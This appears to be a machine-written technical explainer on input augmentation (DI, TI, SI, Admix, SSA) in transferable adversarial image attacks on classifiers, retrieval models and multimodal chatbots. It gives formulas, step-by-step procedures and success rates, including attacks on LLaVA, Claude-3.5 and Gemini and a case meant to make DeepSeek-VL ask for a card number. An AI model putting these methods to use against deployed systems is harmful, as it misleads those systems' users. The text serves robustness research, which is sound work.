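# Input augmentation in transferable adversarial attacks on vision-language models

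## What is a transfer attack, and where does image augmentation enter it?

An adversarial image is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a neural network answer wrongly about it. Anyone with full access to the network can make one fairly easily by calculating whether brightening or darkening each pixel pushes the network toward a mistake, adjusting all the pixels slightly in those directions, and repeating the process. Researchers call having this access the white-box setting. Most deployed systems do not allow it because their owners keep the weights private.

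In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the alteration on a surrogate model, whose internals they can access, and then tries the altered image on the victim model, whose internals they can't. This sometimes works, which Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, attribute to different networks learning similar decision boundaries around the same image, so a change that crosses one boundary often crosses the other too. Because the method needs nothing from the victim model, it is also an easy way to test how robust a model is.

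Often, though, the image fools only the surrogate. Input augmentation is one of the main remedies. At every step, the attacker resizes, shifts, darkens or otherwise transforms the image before computing the nudge, so that the alteration depends less on the surrogate's response to one exact arrangement of pixels. Researchers developed these methods against classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Whether they help as much against models that match pictures with captions, or against chatbots that answer questions about pictures, depends a good deal on what counts as success.

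### What the attacker may do

In the standard threat model, the attacker has full access to the surrogate model and no access to the victim. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, state the strict version for chatbots, in which the attacker does not know the victim's architecture or weights and may not send it trial images. The attacker changes only the image, not the user's question.

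The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how far any pixel value may move. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight levels. Budgets differ widely between research areas. Work on classifiers mostly uses 16/255, Zhang and colleagues use 8/255 against chatbots, and *On Success and Simplicity* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2/255 against retrieval models. Comparisons between attacks need to account for the budget because it affects success rates. When Ren and colleagues raised it from 2/255 to 16/255, one older attack's success rate rose from 32% to 47% on the same pair of models.

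An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim's answer becomes wrong in any way, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the victim gives an answer that the attacker chose in advance. Targeted attacks are much harder. As one sign of this, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of the field, allows untargeted attacks 10 steps and targeted attacks 300.

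### The attack loop, with and without augmentation

Write $F$ for the surrogate, $x$ for the clean image, $y$ for its correct label, and $J$ for the loss, a number that grows as the surrogate's output moves away from $y$. The simplest attack takes the gradient of $J$ with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by the whole budget in that direction. The iterative version starts from $x_0 = x$ and takes smaller steps:

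$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(F(x_t), y))\}$$

Here α is the step size, and Clip keeps each pixel within ε of its original value. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the chosen label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, to lower the loss for that label.

Dong and colleagues added momentum. Their method, MI-FGSM (MI from here on), keeps a running sum of past gradients and steps along the sign of that sum:

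$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(F(x_t), y)}{\|\nabla_x J(F(x_t), y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\}$$

The decay factor μ sets how much weight the earlier directions keep. With μ = 0, the method is the plain iterative attack. With μ = 1, a common setting, the first gradient counts as much as the latest. The method divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute values because the raw size varies a lot from step to step, and one large gradient would otherwise outweigh the rest.

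Augmentation changes a single term. In place of the gradient at $x_t$, the attacker uses an average over N transformed copies, or views:

$$\bar{\nabla}_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J(F(T_i(x_t)), y)$$

Everything else in MI stays the same. Each $T_i$ is usually a fresh random transformation, though some methods use a fixed set. $T_i$ must be differentiable because the gradient has to run back through it to the original pixels. The attacker uses the transformed views only to compute the gradient, and the victim receives the final perturbed image at its normal size and position. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the earliest method of this kind, which sets N to 1 and transforms the image at each step with some probability. Recent methods use more views. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced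 Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Liang, Cao and Xiao, 2026) averages over 20, which requires 200 gradient computations per image over ten steps.

Wang and colleagues ran these attacks under the same conditions, so their benchmark gives an initial comparison of how much each addition helps. The surrogate is ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and the perturbation budget is 16/255. VGG-16 is also convolutional, while ViT is a transformer, which processes the image as a sequence of patches. The figures are untargeted success rates in percent.

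| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 |
| Iterative | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 |
| MI | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 |
| MI with random resizing and padding | 98.7 | 71.0 | 27.5 |

The second row shows the problem this literature tries to solve. More steps make the attack almost perfect on the surrogate but less successful on every other model. Xie and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a network that fits its training data and fails on new data. Adding momentum recovers the lost transfer. Adding augmentation as well lowers the success rate on the surrogate by about one point and nearly doubles it on ViT, although the attack still fails there on roughly three quarters of the images.

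Wang and colleagues sort more than a hundred transfer attacks into six families, most of which correspond to a term in the formulas above. Gradient-based methods such as MI change how $g$ builds up. Input transformations change the image that enters $F$. A third family replaces $J$, typically with a loss on the network's internal features. Model-related methods change how signals pass forward or backward through $F$, and ensemble methods use several surrogates at once. Generation-based attacks instead train a second network to produce the perturbation directly. Because the families mostly affect different terms, attackers can combine them and usually do, so readers often cannot tell how much of a reported result came from the augmentation.

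### Three kinds of victim

A classifier picks one label from a fixed list. The attacker only needs some other label to come out on top.

An image-text retrieval model turns images and captions into vectors and ranks captions for an image, or images for a caption, by how well the two match. Ren and colleagues distinguish two designs. Aligned models, such as CLIP, use separate encoders to map images and captions into one shared space. Fused models, such as ALBEF and TCL, combine the image and text streams in further layers and take the vector from the last one. Because retrieval models have no list of labels, the attacker pushes the image's vector away from the vectors of its own captions. Many attacks in this area also alter the caption, usually by replacing one word.

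A multimodal chatbot chains three parts together. A vision encoder $f$ turns the image into vectors, roughly one per patch. A projector $M$ maps those vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. The language model $L$ then writes text from them and from the user's prompt:

$$\text{answer} = L(M(f(\text{image})), \text{prompt})$$

Running the attack loop through the whole vision-language model takes a lot of compute. A common shortcut is to use a public image encoder as the surrogate, without a language model, and perturb the image so that the encoder's output is as different as possible from its output for the clean image.

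The attacker has shifted the output of a surrogate encoder, but the victim runs its own $f$, perhaps with a different architecture and different training data. For an attack on a chatbot to work, the perturbation must also shift the output of the victim's $f$, and that shift must then pass through $M$ and $L$ and change the text. Zhang and colleagues call these two conditions cross-encoder transferability and encoder-to-model transferability.

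Their experiments give a rough check of each condition. Results on LLaVA, an open chatbot that uses a CLIP-L/14 encoder, illustrate the first. The attack spoiled 55.4% of LLaVA's captions when the surrogate was also CLIP-L/14. The rate was 36.6% with a smaller CLIP encoder and 34.2% with SigLIP, a similar image-text encoder from another group. It fell to 19.6% with DINOv2, an encoder that learned from images without any text.

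The effect of the second condition is visible when the encoders match. The first condition should then be met almost automatically, yet the attack failed on close to half of LLaVA's captions. The same attack succeeded 99.8% of the time on OpenFlamingo, another open chatbot that uses a CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder. Much of that gap presumably comes from the parts after the encoder. Some of it may be because OpenFlamingo is a weak model: it misclassified 54% of unperturbed images in a simple ten-category test, against 7.2% for LLaVA.

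### What counts as a success

For a classifier, the attack success rate is the share of attacked images that receive a wrong label. This rate can overstate an attack's effect, because models also mislabel some clean images. Xie and colleagues avoided this by using only images that every network in the test classified correctly, but not everyone does so. On questions about text in photographs, Zhang and colleagues list a rate of 64.2% for their attack on LLaVA and 51.2% for clean images, so the attack's contribution looks closer to 13 points than to 64.

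For retrieval, Ren and colleagues count the share of originally correct matches that no longer rank among the top k results. At k = 1, an attack only has to make one wrong caption rank above the right one. SGA, a widely used attack on both image and caption, succeeded on 32.39% of cases at rank 1 when moved from ALBEF to a CLIP model, but on only 8.64% at rank 10. *MAA* (2025), which also reports rank 5, shows the same steep decline. In Ren and colleagues' comparison, altering the caption alone already reached 29.20% at rank 1, and altering the image alone reached 8.34%, so we can infer very little about the image perturbation from a combined score of 32%.

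Chatbots produce free text, so an attack's success on them can be measured in several ways. The simplest is a yes/no question. Liang and colleagues showed three chatbots attacked versions of 100 photographs, asked whether each was a photo of its true label, and counted "No" as a success. They also asked what the main object was in the same images, and had another model judge whether the reply was correct. Under SIA, an attack that transforms blocks of the image separately, the attack on Qwen2-VL succeeded on 83 images by the yes/no question and 70 by the open one. At least 13 images therefore made Qwen2-VL deny the correct label even though it could still name the object when asked openly. For Claude-3.5, the attack succeeded on 49 images by the yes/no question and 68 by the open one. A plausible reason for the difference is that the yes/no question contains the right answer, and chatbots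 differ in how readily they agree with a suggestion. The open question is also an imperfect measure, because a chatbot can name a different object even in a photo that hasn't been attacked.

To evaluate attacks on captioning, Zhang and colleagues show a judge model the clean image and the victim model's caption of the attacked image, and ask whether the caption could reasonably describe the clean image. They compared four judges on 100 examples. Pairs of judges agreed on 84% to 98% of the examples, and all four agreed on 82%. That is probably enough agreement to separate two attacks ten points apart, but less so for gaps of two or three points.

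CLIPScore uses CLIP instead of a judge to measure how similar the victim's text is to the clean image, and a lower score means a stronger attack. It takes little compute and is repeatable, but it yields an average with no natural threshold for success, and the differences are tiny. The attack that spoiled 55.4% of LLaVA's captions lowered the average similarity only from 0.3151 to 0.2971. The two measures can even rank attacks in opposite order. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, Zhang and colleagues compared an attack that pushes the image away from its caption with one that pushes it away from its own clean features. The second attack lowered CLIP similarity slightly more (0.3098 against 0.3115) but had a clearly lower success rate according to the judge (36.9% against 45.6%).

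Targeted attacks need another measure, because a wrong answer is no longer enough. The attacker usually picks a target image, and a judge scores from 0 to 1 how closely the victim's description of the attacked image resembles its description of the target. Papers set different thresholds for success. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) requires a score of 0.3, and also reports how many of three preset keywords the description contains. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) requires 0.5, on a scale where scores between 0.3 and 0.5 mean that the descriptions share a general theme but otherwise differ. The choice of judge also affects how much improvement a paper can measure. When *Beyond Random Starts* had two judges score the same captions, the more lenient one already passed most of them before the improvement under test, so the success rate had less room to rise.

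*VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) includes an attack on a scanned shipping bill whose success depends on the measure used. The attacker wanted the chatbot DeepSeek-VL to produce the phrase "tell me your card number". Given the clean scan, the model described a shipping bill from a named company. Given the perturbed scan, it described a bill payment receipt and invented an account number field and a bank name, but the phrase never appeared. The attack succeeded if the test is whether the answer changed, but failed if the test is whether the attacker's words appeared. Liu and Lao graded it as partial because "account number" belongs to the same category as "card number". DeepSeek-VL was one of the surrogates in this case, so the example illustrates measurement, not transfer. Across all 6,615 pairs of answers in the study, the two answers differed in 66.4% by a simple text comparison, and 0.756%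 contained anything related to the attacker's request.

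## How do resizing, translation smoothing and brightness scaling work?

DI (diverse inputs), TI (translation-invariant smoothing) and SI (scale invariance) are three early methods for transforming the image before the attack loop takes the gradient, and researchers still use them. They date from 2018 and 2019, and the early experiments with them mostly used Inception and ResNet networks. The success rates from those years are mainly of historical interest because both the victim models and the defences are old. On the wider set of victims in Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, DI and SI each add about ten points to MI's average success rate, and TI adds almost nothing.

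### DI: resizing and padding at random

Xie and colleagues took DI's transformation from a defence. Members of the same group had earlier protected classifiers by randomly resizing and padding every incoming image, since many adversarial images stop working once their size or position changes. DI applies the same kind of changes while the attacker computes the perturbation, so that the perturbation survives them. Xie and colleagues also tried rotation and flipping, but resizing with padding transferred best.

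The transformation has a random switch:

$$T(x; p) = \begin{cases} \mathrm{pad}(\mathrm{resize}(x)) & \text{with probability } p \\ x & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}$$

Xie and colleagues set p to 0.5. Their images measured 299 by 299 pixels, and each step of the attack went as follows:

1. With probability 1 − p, leave the image as it is and go straight to step 4.
2. Otherwise draw a whole number r from 299 to 329 and enlarge the image to r by r pixels.
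3. Put the enlarged image at a random position in a frame of 330 by 330 pixels and fill the rest with zeros.
4. Run the surrogate on the result, trace the gradient back to the original 299 by 299 pixels, and update the image as in MI or the plain iterative attack.

These changes are mild. The image grows by at most a tenth, and the larger it gets, the less it can shift within the frame. An image that stays at 299 pixels can move by up to 31 pixels, while one enlarged to 329 can move by only one. DI uses a single view per step, so it needs no more gradients than the attack without it. Any averaging over views happens across steps, mostly through the momentum term.

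The probability p controls how often the surrogate processes a transformed image, so at p = 0 DI is the ordinary attack. At p = 1, every step raises the loss on a slightly enlarged and displaced copy, and the attacker never computes a gradient for the image at its normal size and position, which is how the victim will receive it. These steps usually raise the loss on the untransformed image too, but less efficiently than steps aimed directly at it. Because the number of steps and the perturbation budget are fixed, success on the surrogate can fall.

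With one surrogate, the drop in success is hard to see because an iterative attack fools a single known network by a wide margin. DI left the success rate on Inception-v3 at 99.9%, and the largest drop across four surrogates attacked one at a time was about two points. The margin is much smaller with six surrogates at once, because the same perturbation has to fool all of them. There, adding DI to the plain iterative attack lowered success on the combined surrogate from 96.6% to 88.9%, but raised it from 43.7% to 69.9% on Inception-v3, which was not among the six. When Xie and colleagues increased p from 0 to 1 with several surrogates, transfer kept rising and success on the surrogates kept falling, though a small p gave a good part of the gain with little loss on the surrogates. Using more steps or smaller steps recovered some of the lost success.

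An attack doesn't need to fail on the surrogate to transfer better. In the table below, DI more than doubles the plain attack's transfer without lowering its success on the surrogate. A higher p doesn't always improve transfer, either. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, find that it reduces transfer from adversarially trained surrogates, and point out that this early experiment did not group surrogates by training method.

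The table shows untargeted success rates in percent from Xie and colleagues' main experiment, which used ResNet-152 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 15/255. The last two victim models were trained on perturbed images, some with perturbations computed on other networks.

| Attack | ResNet-152 (surrogate) | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-v3, adversarially trained | Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained |
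|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | 99.1 | 20.8 | 17.2 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| Iterative with DI | 99.2 | 53.8 | 49.0 | 13.0 | 6.9 |
| MI | 99.0 | 50.1 | 44.1 | 18.2 | 9.0 |
| MI with DI | 99.2 | 78.9 | 76.5 | 35.2 | 19.0 |

Against normally trained victim models, DI alone helps about as much as momentum alone, and combining them works better than either one. However, these results come from ResNet-152, the most favourable of the four surrogates. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, MI with DI had a success rate of 63.9% on Inception-v4 and only 14.3% on the adversarially trained Inception-v3.

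Xie and colleagues also ran the attack against entries from a 2017 competition at the NIPS machine learning conference. MI with DI had an average success rate of 73.0%, against 66.4% for MI, the method that had won the attack track. These averages understate DI's gain because three of the six victims were also surrogates, which every attack fooled more than 90% of the time. On the three defence entries, the average rose from about 36% to 51%. The largest gain, from 45.7% to 69.8%, was against an entry that used random resizing and padding as its defence, so some of DI's early success came against the same transformation it applies during the attack.

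### TI: blurring the gradient

By 2018, attackers could fool ordinary classifiers fairly reliably but defended ones only occasionally. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2019) proposed TI to narrow this gap. The paper argues that ordinary classifiers rely on similar regions of an image, so a perturbation fitted to one network's regions also affects the regions another relies on. It argues that defended classifiers rely on different regions, either because they trained on different data or because they transform the image before classifying it. The paper supports this with example heat maps of the influential regions, which illustrate the idea more than they prove it.

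Their remedy was to make the perturbation less dependent on exact position. Write $T_{ij}(x)$ for the image shifted by $i$ pixels along one axis and $j$ along the other. Instead of maximising the loss on $x$ alone, the attacker maximises a weighted sum over all shifts of up to $k$ pixels, within the usual perturbation budget:

$$\max_{x} \sum_{i=-k}^{k} \sum_{j=-k}^{k} w_{ij}\, J(F(T_{ij}(x)), y)$$

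Done directly, this takes $(2k+1)^2$ gradients at every step, or 225 for $k = 7$. Dong and colleagues reduce them to one. By the chain rule, the gradient for a shifted image, expressed in terms of the original pixels, is the gradient at the shifted image moved back by the same amount:

$$\nabla_x J(F(T_{ij}(x)), y) = T_{-i,-j}\big(\nabla J \,|_{\,T_{ij}(x)}\big)$$

Apart from pixels that leave the frame, this is exact. The approximation comes next. Dong and colleagues assume that for small shifts the gradient at the shifted image is nearly the gradient at the unshifted one, $\nabla J|_{T_{ij}(x)} \approx \nabla J|_{x}$. Every term in the sum then uses the same gradient, displaced by a different amount:

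$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, T_{-i,-j}\big(\nabla J|_{x}\big) = W * \nabla J|_{x}$$

The star stands for convolution, and $W$ is a small grid of weights, called a kernel. Convolving the gradient with $W$ blurs it if the weights are positive and add up to one. At each step, the attacker computes the ordinary gradient without running the surrogate on any shifted images, blurs that gradient with $W$, and passes the result to MI or another update rule.

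A row of four pixels shows what the blur does. Suppose the gradient is (4, −2, 4, −2) and the kernel is (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), which corresponds to shifts of at most one pixel. The two interior positions become:

$$\tfrac14(4) + \tfrac12(-2) + \tfrac14(4) = +1, \qquad \tfrac14(-2) + \tfrac12(4) + \tfrac14(-2) = +1$$

Without smoothing, the attacker would darken the second pixel and brighten the third, but with smoothing the attacker brightens both. Since the update keeps only signs, the change of sign at the second pixel matters far more than the drop in size from 4 to 1. Over a whole image, smoothing removes fine alternating patterns, and the perturbation forms larger smooth patches.

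Dong and colleagues justify the approximation by the tolerance of convolutional networks for small shifts. They moved 1,000 images by up to ten pixels in each direction and found that the average loss of four networks changed smoothly and only slightly. But this experiment measured the loss, and the derivation depends on how the gradient behaves. If shifting an image did not change a network's loss at all, the gradient would move along with the image. Shifting the four-pixel row one place to the right would shift the pattern (4, −2, 4, −2) with it, and moving the pattern back would restore the original. Every term in the average would then be the same, so averaging would not cause any blur. The blur appears only if the gradient stays fixed while the image moves, which tolerance of shifts does not imply. It seems safer to treat TI as a smoothing filter inspired by the idea of averaging over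 shifts, and to judge it by its results.

The kernel's shape and width both affect transfer. Dong and colleagues compared a uniform kernel, one whose weights fall off linearly from the centre, and a Gaussian with standard deviation $k/\sqrt{3}$. They attacked an adversarially trained Inception-v3 using momentum and DI, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The success rate was 32.6% with the uniform kernel, 45.2% with the linear one and 46.9% with the Gaussian, which they chose. Success against defended victims rose with kernel width up to about 15 by 15 pixels and then levelled off, so they used that size for those victims. They used 7 by 7 for ordinary victims, whose influential regions they assumed were similar to the surrogate's.

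The next table shows some of their untargeted success rates from Inception-v3, in percent. The attacks used a budget of 16/255, ten steps and p = 0.7 for DI. HGD is a defence that trains a network to remove the perturbation, and the JPEG defence compresses the image before classifying it.

| Victim | MI | MI with TI | MI with DI | MI with DI and TI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 20.5 | 35.8 | 24.2 | 46.9 |
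| HGD | 6.9 | 25.7 | 9.7 | 38.3 |
| JPEG | 20.3 | 28.2 | 30.7 | 37.0 |
| Inception-v4 | 47.1 | 52.4 | 73.8 | 75.2 |
| ResNet-v2-152 | 38.7 | 41.1 | 58.4 | 59.0 |
| VGG-16 | 50.3 | 63.4 | 62.5 | 74.3 |

Against the defended victims in the first three rows, DI helps much less than TI in two cases, and the two together do far better than either alone. Against Inception-v4 and ResNet-v2-152, DI helps more than TI, and adding TI to DI gains almost nothing. With some other surrogates, adding TI lowers success by a few points. For example, with ResNet-v2-152 as the surrogate, adding TI to MI and DI lowered success on Inception-v4 from 77.8% to 73.9%. Smoothing raises success on VGG-16 by 12 or 13 points even though it has no defence, so something other than defence can also make a victim sensitive to smooth perturbations. The two halves of the table use different kernels, so they don't show how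 the wide kernel would affect ordinary victims.

The main result came from attacks crafted on four undefended surrogates at once. Against eight defences, MI with DI had an average success rate of about 62%, and adding TI raised this to 82%. Several of these defences had looked strong mainly because earlier transfer attacks were poorly suited to them.

### SI: averaging over darkened copies

The "scale" in SI is the scale of the pixel values, so SI changes brightness and leaves the size of the image alone. Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, credit the method to Jiadong Lin and colleagues and use five copies of the image, each half as bright as the one before:

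$$\bar{\nabla}_t = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=0}^{4} \nabla_x J\big(F(x_t / 2^i), y\big)$$

A pixel with value 200 becomes 200, 100, 50, 25 and 12.5 in the five copies. At each step, the attacker runs the surrogate on all five and computes each copy's gradient with respect to the original pixels. The attacker then averages the gradients and uses the result in the usual update. The method uses no randomness. This takes five gradients per step, or 50 over the usual ten steps, compared with 10 for MI, DI and TI.

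Lin and colleagues based SI on a claim about classifiers: that dividing every pixel by 2, 4, 8 or 16 leaves the loss roughly where it was,

$$J(F(x/2^i), y) \approx J(F(x), y)$$

The claim matters because the paper extends the overfitting analogy to transfer, treating the pixels as the weights and the surrogate as the training data. On this view, an attack that uses a single surrogate has trained on too little data and needs more surrogates. Darkening the image is a way to get them without training new models. A classifier that first halves the brightness of its input is, strictly speaking, a different classifier. If its loss on ordinary images is about the same as the original's, it can serve as an additional surrogate, so five copies of an image at different brightness levels can stand in for an ensemble of five models.

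Changing an image's brightness can change a network's loss even when the predicted label stays the same. In a simplified network that only multiplies by weights, adds up the results and sets negative values to zero, without adding constants, halving the pixel values halves every output score, so the order of the labels never changes. With two labels and scores of 4 and 0, the standard classification loss for the correct label is about 0.02. At half brightness, the scores are 2 and 0 and the loss is 0.13. At one sixteenth, they are 0.25 and 0 and the loss is 0.58, close to the 0.69 it would be if both labels were equally likely. The approximation that the loss stays the same is therefore probably worst for the darkest copies. Real networks do add constants, so how well the approximation holds for them has to be measured.

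In the simplified network with two labels, all five copies would give gradients in the same direction, so averaging them would add no variety. SI needs a surrogate that still recognises the darkened image but responds to it somewhat differently than to the original.

Lin and colleagues introduced SI together with a change to the momentum rule, which makes the early results harder to interpret. Their rule, based on an optimisation method by Yurii Nesterov, takes the gradient at the point where momentum would next move the image, $x_t + \alpha\mu g_t$, instead of at $x_t$. When Wang and He tested this rule without augmentation, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate, it raised success on Inception-v4 from 43.6% to 51.7% but hardly changed it on an adversarially trained Inception-v3 (13.1% to 13.5%). Comparing plain MI with SI under the new rule therefore overstates SI's effect on ordinary victims.

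Much of SI's early reputation also came from attacks that used DI, TI and SI together. Wang and He found that the combination raised MI's success rate from 13.1% to 64.1% on the same adversarially trained Inception-v3, but this gain cannot be divided among the three methods. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues isolates SI better because it adds SI alone to MI and keeps everything else fixed. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, adding SI raised success from 57.9% to 70.2% on VGG-16 and from 14.5% to 24.5% on ViT, but only from 40.6% to 40.8% on an adversarially trained model.

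### What each method takes for granted

DI relies on the surrogate being able to process an image of the wrong size. The classifiers in the original experiments expected images 299 pixels a side and received 330. In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Resized-Diverse-Inputs, Diversity-Ensemble and Region Fitting*, Zou, Pan and colleagues (2021) argue that this mismatch distorts the surrogate's output, and that this is why DI could resize images only slightly. Their version always transforms the image, uses a much larger frame, and shrinks the result back to 299 pixels before the surrogate processes it. The larger frame helped only in combination with TI, and without TI's blur, attack success fell as the frame grew.

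Others avoid this problem by shrinking the image instead of enlarging it. Jiang and Chen describe DI as shrinking the image to a fraction of its side length, 0.9 in their main experiment, and padding it back to its original size. Results reported for "DI" may therefore come from an enlarged image in a larger frame or a shrunken image in a frame of the usual size, and the two may give different numbers.

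Whichever version the attacker uses, the surrogate must also still recognise the object at its new size. *S$^4$ST* (2024), which builds an attack on scaling alone, attributes this ability to training. Models learn it from photographs that show objects at many sizes and from training on random crops resized to a standard format, a common practice. Neither convolutional networks nor vision transformers have it by design. DI therefore depends on the surrogate's training as much as on its architecture.

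TI likewise assumes that the surrogate tolerates shifts of the image. Its 15 by 15 kernel represents shifts of up to seven pixels each way. Dong and colleagues tested shifts of up to ten pixels, but only on convolutional networks, and they measured only the loss. TI applies the blur without ever running the surrogate on a shifted image, so an attacker gets no warning if the assumption fails for some other surrogate.

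SI runs the surrogate on its altered copies, so an attacker can check whether the surrogate still recognises them. The darkest copy is hard to recognise, because its brightest possible pixel falls from 255 to about 16 and a person would see an almost black picture. The effect of scaling also depends on the range of pixel values the software uses. Many classifiers expect values from −1 to 1, with zero as mid-grey, and dividing those values by 16 produces a nearly uniform grey image instead of a nearly black one. The surrogate then has to recognise an image with very little contrast, and a network that works well on dark photographs may not work equally well on faded ones.

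## How do image mixing, frequency changes and block or perspective transformations work?

Methods developed after DI, TI and SI distort the image much more. They mix in other photographs, change the image's frequencies, rearrange pieces of it, or tilt it as if the camera had moved. Most also average over 15 or 20 views per step, far more than the earlier methods, so some of the gain credited to a new transformation may come from the extra views.

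### Admix: adding a little of another photograph

Wang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Admix*, extended SI by mixing a small share of another image into each copy. At every step, the attacker draws $m_2$ images $x'$ from other categories, adds each one faintly to the current image, and makes $m_1$ copies of every mixture at different brightness levels. The gradient is an average over both the added images and the brightness levels:

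$$\bar{\nabla}_t = \frac{1}{m_1 m_2}\sum_{x'}\sum_{i=0}^{m_1-1} \nabla_x J\big(F(\gamma_i\,(x_t + \eta\, x')), y\big)$$

Admix uses a strength η of 0.2 and the same factors $\gamma_i = 1/2^i$ as SI, and it reduces to SI when η is zero. With three added images and five brightness levels, the attacker computes 15 gradients per step, or 150 over ten steps.

If a pixel has the value 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the same pixel in the added photograph has the value 0.30, the mixture is 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.66. Four darker copies, each half as bright as the one before, have values of 0.33 and about 0.17, 0.08 and 0.04. The original pixel supplies 0.60 of the 0.66, so the added photograph is only faintly visible in the mixture.

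Brighter copies get more weight in the average. By the chain rule, the gradient through a copy at brightness γ is multiplied by γ when it reaches the original pixels. If the surrogate were equally sensitive to all five copies, the brightest would supply just over half of the total gradient and the darkest about 3%. The same holds for SI.

Admix takes its idea from mixup, a method for training classifiers that blends two images and their labels in the same proportions:

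$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)x', \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y + (1-\lambda)y'$$

A blend of 70% dog and 30% cat thus trains the network to output "70% dog, 30% cat". Admix keeps only the original image's label. If it mixed the labels too, part of every attack step would raise the loss for "cat", pushing the image away from a category it never belonged to.

Wang and colleagues tested mixup itself as an attack on Inception-v3. Success on this surrogate fell from 100% to 71.8%, while transfer to Inception-v4 hardly changed, from 43.6% to 44.2%. Mixup worked better when they kept the original label, and better still when they let the original image dominate, even with mixed labels. Admix, which keeps the original label and lets the original image dominate, worked best.

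With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Admix raised the success rate on Inception-v4 from SI's 69.4% to 82.6%, and on an adversarially trained Inception-v3 from 32.5% to 39.0%. It used three times as many gradients as SI. Adding more than three images, which takes still more gradients, tended to reduce transfer to ordinary victim models but kept improving transfer to adversarially trained ones.

Their explanation is that the second image moves the first closer to the boundary between categories, where the gradient gives a more accurate direction. To test this, they replaced the faint overlay with CutMix, which pastes a patch of the second image over the first. CutMix transferred much worse than Admix. But CutMix also hides part of the original object, which could itself hurt the attack, so the test is only weak evidence for the boundary explanation.

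### SSA: rescaling the image's frequencies

An image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that set the overall light and dark areas to fine ones that carry edges and texture. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) calculates how much of each pattern the image contains, and its inverse rebuilds the image exactly. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack*, used this transform to build SSA (spectrum simulation). Writing $\mathcal{D}$ for the transform, each view is

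$$T(x) = \mathcal{D}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{D}(x + \xi) \odot M\big)$$

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. At each step of the attack:

1. Add random Gaussian noise ξ to the image, with a standard deviation equal to the perturbation budget.
2. Take the DCT of the whole image, separately for each colour channel.
3. Multiply every frequency component by its own random factor between 0.5 and 1.5. These factors form the mask M.
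4. Invert the transform and compute the surrogate's gradient for the resulting image.
5. Repeat this 20 times with new noise and a new mask, and average the gradients.

Two pixels with values 0.6 and 0.2 can illustrate the effect if we leave out the noise. Up to a constant, their transform consists of their average, 0.4, and half their difference, 0.2. If the mask multiplies the average by 1.2 and the half-difference by 0.5, these become 0.48 and 0.10. Inverting the transform gives pixels of 0.58 and 0.38, so the pair is brighter overall and has half the contrast. On a full image, the mask scales each of tens of thousands of patterns by its own factor, which changes texture and shading everywhere while objects stay in place.

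The word "simulation" in the name refers to a quantity that Long and colleagues call the spectrum saliency map. It is the gradient of the loss with respect to each frequency component instead of each pixel:

$$S = \frac{\partial J(F(x), y)}{\partial \mathcal{D}(x)}$$

A large entry means that a small change in the strength of that pattern would change the loss a lot. Long and colleagues averaged these maps over many images and found that they differed clearly between Inception-v3, Inception-v4, ResNet-152 and an adversarially trained network. They infer that networks use similar regions of an image but rely on different frequencies. A surrogate that relied on the same frequencies as the victim would be a better stand-in for it, so SSA changes the surrogate's map at random, which may produce maps similar to the victim's.

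The attack doesn't imitate a particular victim, because the attacker never sees the victim's map and nothing in the procedure moves the surrogate's map toward it. Long and colleagues note that multiplication can turn one matrix into another if the first is invertible, but they acknowledge that the surrogate's map may not be invertible and that the victim's is unknown. The evidence that random changes cover the differences between models is a visual comparison of averaged maps.

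By the chain rule, a view's gradient in frequency terms is $M \odot S$, with S computed at the altered image, so the mask affects the gradient both by multiplying S and by changing the image. The multiplication reweights the frequencies, but the factors average to 1, and over 20 views the average factor for any one frequency will typically be within about 10% of 1, so most of the reweighting cancels out. The remaining effect comes mainly from the surrogate processing 20 different images, which is how the other augmentation methods work too.

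Even so, working with frequencies seems to help. When Long and colleagues applied the same noise and random factors to pixels instead, the average success rate with Inception-v3 as the surrogate was 15 percentage points lower. Cutting the image into small blocks before the transform also reduced transfer, and transforming the whole image at once worked best. The noise and the random factors each helped alone, but using both helped most.

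With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, SSA with momentum succeeded on 88.2% of images against Inception-v4, compared with 50.6% for MI. Wang and He's variance tuning is a fairer comparison because it also samples 20 extra points per step, though only from the immediate neighbourhood of the current image. It reached 75.0%, so SSA's transformation added about 13 percentage points at a similar number of gradients.

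### SIA and BSR: working on blocks

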